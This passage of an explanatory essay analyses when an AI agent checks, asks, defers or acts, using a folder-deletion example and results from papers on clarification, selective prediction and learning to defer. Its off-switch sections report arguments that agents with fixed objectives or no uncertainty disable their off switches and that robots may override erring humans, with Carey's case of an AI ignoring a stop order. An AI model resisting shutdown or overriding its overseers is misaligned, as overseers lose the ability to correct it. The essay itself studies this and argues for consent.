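At p = 0.3 the rebuild is worth nothing. A pass raises the probability to only about 0.885, below the 0.95 needed to delete the folder, and a failure lowers it to 0.04. The agent leaves the folder alone either way, so it shouldn't run the check even if it takes no effort. Perfect information would still be worth 0.3, because it could lead the agent to delete the folder.

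In general, suppose one action is best whatever the answer turns out to be. The value of waiting for the answer is then that action's expected value averaged over the possible answers. Expected value is a sum weighted by probabilities, and the updated probabilities average out to the original ones, as they did for the search of the build scripts. The average therefore equals the action's expected value now, so waiting gains nothing. No other action could be better now, because it would then have to be better after at least one of the answers.

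If the best action depends on the answer, the agent does better after some answers and no worse after the rest, so the value of information is never negative before subtracting the burden of getting the answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that question their users, provided that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and the question doesn't change the available actions or their values.

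An agent that always acts on the result of its checks doesn't get this guarantee. If it deletes whenever a check passes, then at p = 0.3 it gains an expected 0.27 from correct deletions and loses an expected 0.665 from wrong ones. The net expected loss is 0.395, even though the check is right at least nine times out of ten for either kind of folder.

Medicine has plenty of tests that can't change a decision. In an example from the National Academies Press' *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient's chest pain indicates a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start drug treatment well below 76%, so neither result would change that decision. Bisoffi and colleagues mention earlier studies in which health workers prescribed malaria drugs even after a negative test, which made the test useless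 in those cases, however accurate it was.

A fact can also have a large effect on the outcome without being worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents planning tasks in which some of the records are out of date. In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. A change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so that question is worth asking.

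### Reducing uncertainty for its own sake

Many systems choose their questions by how much uncertainty the answers are expected to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at p = 0.5. Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy from learning the answer.

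For the folder, this criterion ranks checks in the wrong order. The rebuild removes an average of 0.55 bits at p = 0.3, where it is worth nothing, and 0.24 bits at p = 0.9, where it is worth 0.715. An agent that could check only one of two such folders and chose by information gain would check the one at p = 0.3, which it will keep whatever the result. Entropy doesn't depend on B or H, so it can't reflect that the decision threshold is 0.95 rather than 0.5.

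A useful answer can make the agent less certain. At p = 0.96, the agent would delete the folder if it couldn't check. If it checks and the rebuild fails, the probability falls to 0.72 and the entropy rises from 0.24 to 0.86 bits, but this result prevents a bad deletion. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that a search can leave a language model more uncertain, and attributes this to misleading text and imperfect updating. Those are real problems, but an agent that updates perfectly can also become less certain. A reward for each fall in entropy would penalise the agent for finding out that it was about to make a mistake.

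Information gain can be calculated without specifying benefits and harms. It is a reasonable substitute for the value of information when knowledge is itself the goal, or when nobody can yet say what decisions the knowledge will inform. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal if the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth.

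### Language models that calculate the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that does this calculation before deciding whether to ask its user something. On each turn:

1. The language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or, in a medical task, each disease the patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
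3. It predicts how the user would answer each question under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. It adds each hypothetical answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again. This fresh judgement takes the place of Bayes' rule.
5. The agent finds the expected value of the best action after each answer, averages these values, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
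6. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the best one and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In the game 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 conditions from real doctor-patient conversations, for a reward of 10. In flight booking, it saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In online shopping, it had to buy the right product after the researchers removed details from the request, so "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

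The strongest competitor was an agent that kept asking questions until its stated confidence passed a cut-off, which the researchers tuned separately for each task and cost. Other agents asked a fixed number of questions, asked none, or decided for themselves when they were confident enough to stop.

Two example conversations from Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the agent that calculated values stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, with a stated confidence of only 55%. The agent with a 90% cut-off asked 17 questions and gave the same answer. In the medical case, the cut-off agent reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The other agent asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. The medical case had ten times as much at stake, so another question was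 worth asking even at 90% confidence. These conversations were chosen as illustrations, so they are better evidence of how the method works than of how much it helps.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. That count must treat some narrow losses as matches. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40 on the combined animal and medical tasks, while the new method scored 14.14. But a method that needs no tuning is useful even if it only comes close to the best tuned alternative, which a developer would have to find by trial and error.

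The method's clear losses came when the penalty for asking questions was high. With Gemini, it led by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while the best strategy, asking nothing, scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would not do worse on average than one that never asks, because it could always choose not to ask. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of some questions or acted badly on the answers.

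Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free", but someone still has to set the rewards and the penalty for asking a question. These are easier to choose sensibly than a confidence cut-off, because they describe the user's situation and don't depend on the quirks of a model's confidence scores. Using the same penalty for every question is still crude, since the tenth interruption probably bothers a user more than the first.

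### Asking now or being corrected later

Users can often correct an agent after it acts, so acting is also a way to gather information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, accounts for this. In its question-answering version, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities. The model then proposes five questions, simulates an answer to each under every hypothesis, drafts the response it would give after each answer, and rates that response against the hypotheses. REVOIR asks the best question only if asking has a higher net value than responding at once. The value of responding at once includes the expected benefit of a correction when the user can object to the response.

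The first test used ambiguous questions like "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", whose answer depends on which film the user means. Another language model played the user, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and no opportunity for corrections, answering immediately scored 0.495. REVOIR's best score was 0.553, after 5.6 questions on average. A version that pursued information gain scored at most 0.540, even with up to nine questions. A majority vote among 20 runs of an ordinary agent scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more than three times as much computation.

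These gains look small because the scale is compressed. Even when the same model could see the correct answer and had to put it in its own words, it scored only 0.619, and REVOIR closed almost half the gap to that score.

When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions. At its most generous budget, it went from asking 5.6 questions to asking 2.6 and receiving 1.3 corrections, and it scored slightly higher. The other methods ended up with more questions and corrections in total. Correcting a wrong answer here takes the user only a moment, but if an agent deletes the only copy of last month's results, a correction can't bring them back.

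The second test was a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook while respecting preferences it didn't know, such as using non-dairy milk. For users unlike those in its examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked, by about six points. The test barely penalized questions, so REVOIR must have beaten that agent by making better use of the answers, and it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. Without those examples, it roughly equalled the agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions, which is the better evidence that it chose its questions well.

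Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering without asking any questions, beat every method that asked them. It tended to list an answer for each possible meaning, such as who played Santa in the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The judge didn't penalise long answers, so one response was good enough whatever the user meant, and a question could hardly improve on it. A user who wanted one name might rate such a list lower than the judge did.

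### Where the estimates come from, and how they fail

The calculation needs probabilities, the accuracy of each check, and predictions of what people will say. A language model can supply all of these, but not always well.

Confidence scores can be badly wrong. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a model how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly without looking anything up. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the scores against a set of questions with known answers cut the gap to 0.029. Calculating what to do with the probabilities was less of an obstacle. In a game about which boxes to inspect before choosing one, a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best strategy once it had the probabilities. In realistic tasks, giving agents explicit estimates improved their choices between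 checking and committing. For a task that involved reading data files, the researchers trained a separate small program to guess each file's format from its name.

Overconfidence does more harm when a check is available. Suppose the agent assigns the folder a probability of 0.995 when the evidence supports only 0.9. That is above the upper information threshold, so the agent skips the check that might have revealed its mistake. On average, the developer loses 1 instead of gaining 0.665.

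The check's accuracy is also an estimate. If the rebuild's specificity were 0.5 instead of 0.95, a pass at p = 0.9 would raise the probability to only 0.942, too low to justify deletion. An agent that still assumed 0.95 would delete the folder anyway. Such figures are often uncertain even in medicine. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect the spread of lung cancer within the chest, with sensitivity estimates from 29% to 95%. Early studies also tend to compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers, which makes a test look better than it is. A developer who measured the rebuild's accuracy only on obvious build output and obvious personal files would make the same mistake.

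Models are not good at choosing the questions that matter. Tang and colleagues tested this with 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts that the agent's records lacked. They used optimisation software to calculate how badly even the safest plan could turn out if the agent didn't know a given fact. This measure, minimax regret, is based on the worst case and needs no probabilities, but it too is zero when one plan is best either way. They paired facts that mattered with similar ones that didn't. In a task with two vehicles, learning that the first had to be back by 10:00 changed the best plan, but learning that the second had to be back by 10:40 did not. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Planning ability wasn't the main problem. On a scale where 0 is an optimal plan and 1 is one that can't be carried out, the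 best model's first plan averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

The same task shows a limitation of valuing questions one at a time, as both Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do. A 25-minute limit on each ride didn't change the best plan for an agent that knew only the records, but it did for one that knew all the other facts. An agent that looks only one question ahead would therefore see no reason to ask about the limit at the start.

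Simulated users can make asking look more valuable than it is. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. Suppose the developer knows whether the folder is disposable, so that a full reply would be worth 0.9 at p = 0.9. Asking would then be worth about 0.84 if 7% of replies omitted the answer, but only about 0.51 if 43% did, which is less than the 0.715 the agent could get from running the rebuild itself.

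## When to defer to a human

The agent can also leave the decision to the developer. Deferring interrupts her and delays the work, which we count as a loss, c. We first assume that she is reliable, meaning that she deletes the folder if it is disposable and keeps it otherwise.

### Chow's reject rule

If the folder is disposable, deleting it now and deferring lead to the same deletion, but deferring costs c. If it isn't, deleting it now loses H, while deferring still costs only c. Deferring is therefore better than deleting whenever (1 − p)H > c, so the agent should act on its own only if

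p > 1 − c/H.

With H = 19 and c = 0.2, this threshold is about 0.989. Deferring is worth pB − c, so it is better than leaving the folder alone only when p exceeds c/B, or 0.2. Below that, the folder is too unlikely to be disposable to justify interrupting the human.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, and the recogniser should reject an input when its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class case. With c = 0.2, the recogniser rejects inputs whose probability of belonging to the first class is between 0.2 and 0.8. It doesn't need exact probabilities, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the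 same answer. The folder's thresholds are asymmetrical because a wrong deletion is nineteen times as bad as needlessly keeping the folder.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a calibrated model, the only confidence threshold that minimises expected loss is 1 − c/H, where c is the loss from an escalation and H is the loss from a mistake. If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should act when its confidence is at least 75%. Their models have only this upper threshold because they don't have the option of doing nothing.

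In selective prediction, a system answers only some cases, and the share it answers is its coverage. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors, and Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose an operator lowers the threshold for rejecting a case from a 10% chance of error to 9%. The newly rejected cases each had about a 9.5% chance of error, so rejecting a thousand of them avoids about 95 errors. An operator who knows how many cases the system rejects at each threshold can therefore calculate its error rate without grading any answers, provided the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's single-threshold rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

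The penalty for rejection can also vary from case to case, as it does in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, asking a developer a question is much more disruptive at three in the morning than when she is at her desk.

### Four options for the folder

The agent can also run the rebuild, which is worth 1.85p − 1 after its cost. Comparing all four options gives these regions:

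| Cost of deferring, c | Leave alone | Defer | Check, delete if it passes | Delete now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.997 | never | above 0.997 |
| 0.2 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.941 | 0.941 to 0.992 | above 0.992 |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.588 | 0.588 to 0.992 | above 0.992 |
| 0.6 | below 0.541 | never | 0.541 to 0.992 | above 0.992 |

With c = 0.2 and p = 0.9, deferring is worth 0.7 and checking 0.665, so the agent should defer. At p = 0.97 it should check instead, because the rebuild subtracts only a quarter as much value as deferring does, and a folder this likely to be disposable will rarely fail it. Once c rises above about 0.54, deferring is never the best option. If the rebuild weren't available, deferring would still be best at some values of p until c reached 0.95.

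The table assumes that the agent can't check first and then defer. If it can, it should often do both. At p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the agent can run the rebuild, then delete the folder if the rebuild passes and defer if it fails. This is worth 0.718, slightly more than deferring at once, because the developer has to step in less than a fifth of the time. At p = 0.3, the agent should leave the folder alone if the rebuild fails and defer if it passes. This is worth 0.159, compared with 0.1 for deferring at once.

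### When the person can be wrong

Now suppose the developer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the folder is disposable. At p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, deferring is worth 0.7 − 2.8e. An error rate of 2% lowers this to 0.644, which is less than the value of the rebuild, and an error rate of 25% lowers it to zero.

The developer's error rate will differ between folders. She surely remembers a folder she made yesterday, but she may have no idea what a package manager created three years ago. Even if the agent assigns both folders p = 0.9, it should defer to her on the first and run the rebuild on the second.

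In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) train a classifier to take a person's accuracy into account when deciding whether to hand over a case. Standard rejection methods apply a fixed penalty each time the program hands over a case. Their method, learning to defer, instead uses the loss from the person's decision on that case, so the program learns to hand over cases where the person does better. They prove that standard rejection is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input. In their example, a program is poor at detecting melanoma that lacks pigment, so rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the program should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is excellent at diagnosing some other illness, the program should hand over those cases even when it is fairly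 confident.

Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, including one who was biased and one who was inconsistent. The method made the combined system more accurate, less biased or both. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a second function that chooses between the classifier and the expert, using only samples of the expert's past decisions. Their training objective is consistent, meaning that, with enough data, minimising it leads to the best combined system. An agent on one developer's laptop will rarely have many such samples. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, which works to the extent that people find the same cases hard.

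Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people who receive advice from an AI mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the advice when it would help most. He concludes that people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI. The argument is strongest where the AI is more accurate than the person, and much weaker where the person knows something the AI can't observe, such as what she meant to keep.

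Doctors face a similar choice when they refer patients to specialists. Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, interviewed German primary care doctors about 26 patients and used Pauker and Kassirer's model to interpret the answers. A doctor with cardiologists' direct phone numbers referred patients readily, while one who had to get past reception staff described a higher barrier, which is a difference in c. Some doctors also thought cardiologists were too quick to perform invasive procedures, so they sent low-risk patients to a cardiologist who didn't perform them. In effect, they chose whom to defer to based on the mistakes each specialist was likely to make. The sample was nine doctors describing their own reasoning, so we can't infer from it how large these effects are.

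Lin and colleagues likewise argue that the decision to intervene should depend on whether it would change the outcome, rather than on how likely the agent is to fail.

### Uncertainty about what the person wants

So far the agent has lacked a fact about the folder, but it may instead be unsure what the developer wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of uncertainty to address a safety problem. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The paper examines when an agent would leave the switch alone.

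In their game, a robot has a proposed action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, for an expected value of E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

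E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Like the value of information, this is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice accepts with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she would accept. Asking is then worth 40.5, and booking at once is worth 40.

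The same formula applies to the folder if U is 1 with probability p and −19 otherwise. Deferring then gains 0.9 over the best alternative at p = 0.9, but only 0.019 at p = 0.999. The off-switch result is Chow's rule with c = 0, where the threshold for acting alone is 1. If c is positive, a sufficiently confident robot stops deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result holds only if feedback is free.

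Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible. Although an overconfident robot is difficult to correct, one with too little confidence can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

The person also has to know enough to judge the proposal. Garber and colleagues give an example with deleted files. A user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that works on just one version, and only the agent knows which one. Each combination is equally likely:

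| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "Shall I run it?", the user's best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The agent does better, averaging 1.75, by running the code for version 1.0 without asking and asking only about the code for version 2.0. Always asking does worse because the user is approving code without knowing which version it is for. If the agent could add "this is for version 2.0", the user could always choose correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. An agent that defers should therefore include its evidence with the request.

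### Human error and wrong priors

A more basic objection is that people make mistakes even when they are well informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise it themselves with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a "noisily rational" person, who is more likely to err when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes

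σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how quickly the person's probability of approving rises with U, and a correction is when the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the person's approval closely tracks what is good for her, while a robot should act alone if it is confident and the person is erratic. Two later papers, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), extend the model to other kinds of irrationality. The second proves that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person is imperfectly rational.

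The noisy model underestimates how often people make serious errors. With its noise parameter set to 1, a developer would needlessly keep a disposable folder 27% of the time, but would approve a deletion worth −19 less than once in a hundred million times. A developer who has forgotten what the folder contains would approve that deletion far more often.

Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make deferring worse than acting. In the second hotel example, suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because she is deceiving herself or the assistant mishears her. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Alice's answer is still useful evidence, but deferring commits the assistant to obeying it. If ε were 2% and the assistant could choose freely after hearing the answer, it would book the hotel whatever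 she said.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, accept this conclusion. They prove that when a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that infers her preferences from the orders can serve her better than one that always obeys. On this view, a good agent should refuse to defer to a toddler.

That reply assumes that the robot's prior, its initial beliefs about what people want, is sound. Neth points out that the off-switch approach was attractive because designers can't write down human preferences correctly, and they are no more likely to write down a correct prior. With a bad prior, the robot will dismiss a sincere "no" as a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an example in which a sign error has a 10% chance of getting into an AI's reward function. In half of the cases with the error, the AI ignores an order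 to stop and does 50 units of harm. That harm lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the maximum of 2 that the AI can achieve when it works properly. Building the AI to obey the stop order regardless of its beliefs raises the expected value to 0.9, but this works only if the AI can't avoid situations where it would receive the order.

Milli and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in simulations. Robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than those that always obeyed. They propose that the robot obey for an initial period and record how often its own method would have followed the person's first order. If that rate is well below 100%, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should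 keep obeying. This test improved performance in the simulations, which used the same simple model of human error as the theory. The researchers recommend that designers err on the side of obedience until robots have better models.

In Neth's example, failing to ask when the prior is wrong is much worse than asking when it is right. At ε = 2%, asking when the prior is right loses about 0.3 out of 40. If the prior is wrong and Alice would lose 40 from the booking, asking reduces her expected loss from 40 to 0.8. An agent that assigns even a small probability to its prior being badly wrong should therefore usually ask. But an agent can only allow for errors it considers possible, and the AI in Carey's example assigned no probability to a sign error.

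### Permission when the agent is almost certain

These arguments all justify deferring on the grounds that the person may improve the decision, so they weaken as p approaches 1. Neth gives a case where that seems wrong. An AI is confident that the right plan to stop climate change is one that will permanently turn the sky orange. Most people would want to be asked, however confident the AI was.

One reason to require permission is that an agent can be highly confident and still wrong if its confidence comes from a faulty source. In Carey's example, the AI ignores an order to stop because it is so confident. He argues that obedience to a stop order should depend on one small piece of verified code, not on the entire prior and reward function being correct.

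The other reason to defer is that the folder belongs to the developer, and this applies even when the agent makes no errors. The agent may correctly predict that she would agree to the deletion, but she still hasn't agreed. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent with all of a person's knowledge needn't defer to get the best result, but their theorem doesn't address whether the agent needs that person's consent. Himmelreich's proposal fits with a requirement for consent, because a person who commits in advance to following an AI has authorised it to decide.

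If designers represent missing permission as a finite penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose they subtract 5 for any deletion without consent. At p = 0.999 and B = 1, the expected gain before the penalty is only 0.98, so the agent doesn't delete the folder. But if the disk is about to stop an important job, B might rise to 10. Deleting without consent is then worth about 5 after the penalty, so the agent goes ahead if it can't reach the developer. A developer who wants the agent to act in emergencies can authorise that beforehand.

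*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee every standard requirement for accepting correction in all situations where an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. The paper therefore treats deference as a separate objective that ranks above the task. Its proposed agent has several rewards in strict order, and uses the task reward only to choose among options that the higher-ranked rewards allow.

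A strict rule blocks good actions when nobody is available to approve them, which matters most when inaction would do serious harm, as with the failed backup. Frequent requests can also lead people to approve them without reading them. Both are reasons to require permission only for actions whose consequences justify it.

### An experiment with three options

Most tests of whether a model knows when not to answer only let it answer or abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) separated two reasons for abstaining by letting models diagnose a patient, ask for more information or defer to a clinician.

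Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra were tested on 50 synthetic patients covering 49 conditions. Each patient appeared with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the recorded evidence, which made 200 states. The models were not told how much evidence was missing. A model that chose to ask a question picked one from a list of those still unanswered in that patient's record. After receiving the recorded answer, it had to diagnose or defer.

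| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. In the most common disagreement, Qwen asked for more information while the other two gave a diagnosis. Qwen asked even in half of the states where all the evidence was already shown. That isn't clearly a mistake, because Qwen could not know that the record was complete.

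Yang and Wu ran two further comparisons with Qwen alone. In the first, they replaced the question Qwen had chosen with a random one from the same list. Across 105 states, Qwen went on to give a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% after the random one. Two statistical methods disagreed narrowly about whether this difference could be due to chance, and Yang and Wu call it inconclusive. The evidence that Qwen's own questions improved correctness was weaker still. Qwen gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of states after its own question and 38.1% after the random one, a difference well within the range of chance, and about 65% of the diagnoses it gave were correct either way. In the 81 states where the two questions differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. Choosing its own questions may have made Qwen more willing to commit to a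 diagnosis, but there is little sign that it helped Qwen judge when committing was safe.

The second comparison was with a version of Qwen that could only diagnose or abstain, which gave 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With three options, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or deferrals, but 43 of the 105 correct ones were lost. Qwen also gave correct diagnoses in some other cases and made at least 12 new wrong ones, for totals of 78 correct and 30 wrong.

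The three-option version made two fewer mistakes but left 29 more cases for someone else. If we treat every undecided case as a handover to a reliable clinician, and ignore the burden of Qwen's questions, the change is worthwhile only when a mistake is at least 14.5 times as bad as a handover. Even then, the difference of two errors could easily be chance. With complete evidence, wrong diagnoses fell from nine in 50 to two, but Qwen gave no diagnosis in 25 of those 50 states because it had asked for information that didn't exist.

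The dataset records each patient's disease but not whether a model should have diagnosed, asked or deferred. Yang and Wu therefore can't say which of the three models chose best, and when they count rescued errors, they treat every deferral of a misdiagnosed case as a success. Judging which action was correct would require knowing the harm of a wrong diagnosis, the burden of asking a question or using a clinician's time, and how often the clinician would be right. Yang and Wu specified none of these in their instructions, and they told the models that they were taking a synthetic test rather than caring for patients. Some of the disagreement in the 137 states may therefore reflect different assumptions about the stakes. Some may also reflect different settings, since Yang and Wu turned off extended reasoning for GPT but left the other two models on their defaults.

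## Decisions in sequence: when to stop searching, and actions that cannot be undone

At p = 0.3, the rebuild was worth nothing as the agent's only check, because even a pass couldn't justify deleting the folder. Suppose the agent can also search the developer's editor history for files from the folder. This second check is as accurate as the rebuild and subtracts the same amount from the plan's value, but its mistakes are unrelated to the rebuild's. Two passes would raise the probability to 0.993, which is enough to justify deletion. The agent can run the rebuild, search the history only if the rebuild passes, and delete the folder only if both pass. The probability of a correct deletion is then 0.243, and that of a wrong one is 0.00175. After subtracting an average of 0.065 for the checks, the plan is worth about 0.14, but an agent that valued one check at a time would never start it because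 the first check is worth nothing alone.

### Looking only one check ahead

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study this problem for programs that must decide how long to think before choosing a move. They prove that whenever the one-step calculation favours another computation, the best policy also continues. But the calculation tends to favour stopping too early, because it often takes more than one piece of evidence to change a decision. Stopping is certainly right only if the calculation would also favour stopping in every situation that further checks could lead to. The folder at p = 0.3 does not meet this condition, because after one pass a second check is clearly worth running.

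An agent often doesn't need to work out every possible sequence of checks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the fact that the value of continuing lies between the value of one more check and the value of perfect information. If these limits are close together, looking further ahead can't change much. For the folder, the limits are 0 and 0.3, and the two-check plan is worth 0.21 before costs.

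The value of perfect information also limits how long an agent should search. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed that value divided by the cost of each computation, which here is 0.3/0.05, or six checks. A single search can run longer, because a pass followed by a failure may leave the agent roughly where it began, with the same reason to continue, and it can't recover the cost of earlier checks by stopping. A sensible agent will therefore occasionally spend more on checks than the decision was worth.

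The first few checks can look useless even when a longer series would be valuable. According to *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, this is why someone with a fixed number of measurements and many identical-looking options often does better to leave some options unmeasured. An agent with time for ten tests and twenty similar software libraries to choose from may learn more by testing a few libraries several times each than by testing ten libraries once.

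### Wald's two boundaries

Mathematicians call this kind of problem optimal stopping. In a classic case from the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts in a statistical research group at Columbia University, wanted to know when someone testing a hypothesis could stop collecting data. Abraham Wald's solution was to continue until the evidence crosses one of two boundaries. The group used this method in war work before Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

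QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* derives the boundaries from probabilities and losses. An observer sees one draw at a time and has to decide which of two distributions is producing them. Let p be the probability that it is the second. Wrongly choosing the first loses L₀, wrongly choosing the second loses L₁, and each draw costs c. If J(p) is the expected loss of an observer who always chooses well, then

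J(p) = min{ pL₀, (1 − p)L₁, c + E[J(p′)] },

where p′ is the probability after the next draw. J appears on both sides because the observer will then face the same choice again. Near 0 or 1, another draw costs c and can hardly reduce the risk of error, so the observer stops. In between there is a range where drawing again is best, unless c is too high. The range certainly disappears once c reaches L₀L₁/(L₀ + L₁). For the folder, L₀ is the forgone benefit of 1 and L₁ is the harm of 19, so no check is worth running if it costs 0.95 or more.

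In QuantEcon's example, both losses are 25 and each draw adds a loss of 1.25. The observer should keep drawing while p is between 0.256 and 0.794. In simulations where the first distribution was the true one, an observer who started at p = 0.5 stopped after 2.82 draws on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per draw led to earlier decisions and more mistakes. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average.

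If the agent can run unlimited independent checks, each as good as the rebuild and each carrying a penalty of 0.05, it should keep checking while p is between about 0.07 and 0.997, compared with 0.54 and 0.992 when it could check only once. So it should investigate even folders that are probably not disposable, and rarely delete anything unexamined. But in practice, independent checks run out quickly. Running the same rebuild twice gives the same answer, and if someone has saved notes in an output directory, every check based on the build scripts will be wrong in the same way. An agent that counts these repeated results as new evidence will become overconfident.

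### Deferring partway through a task

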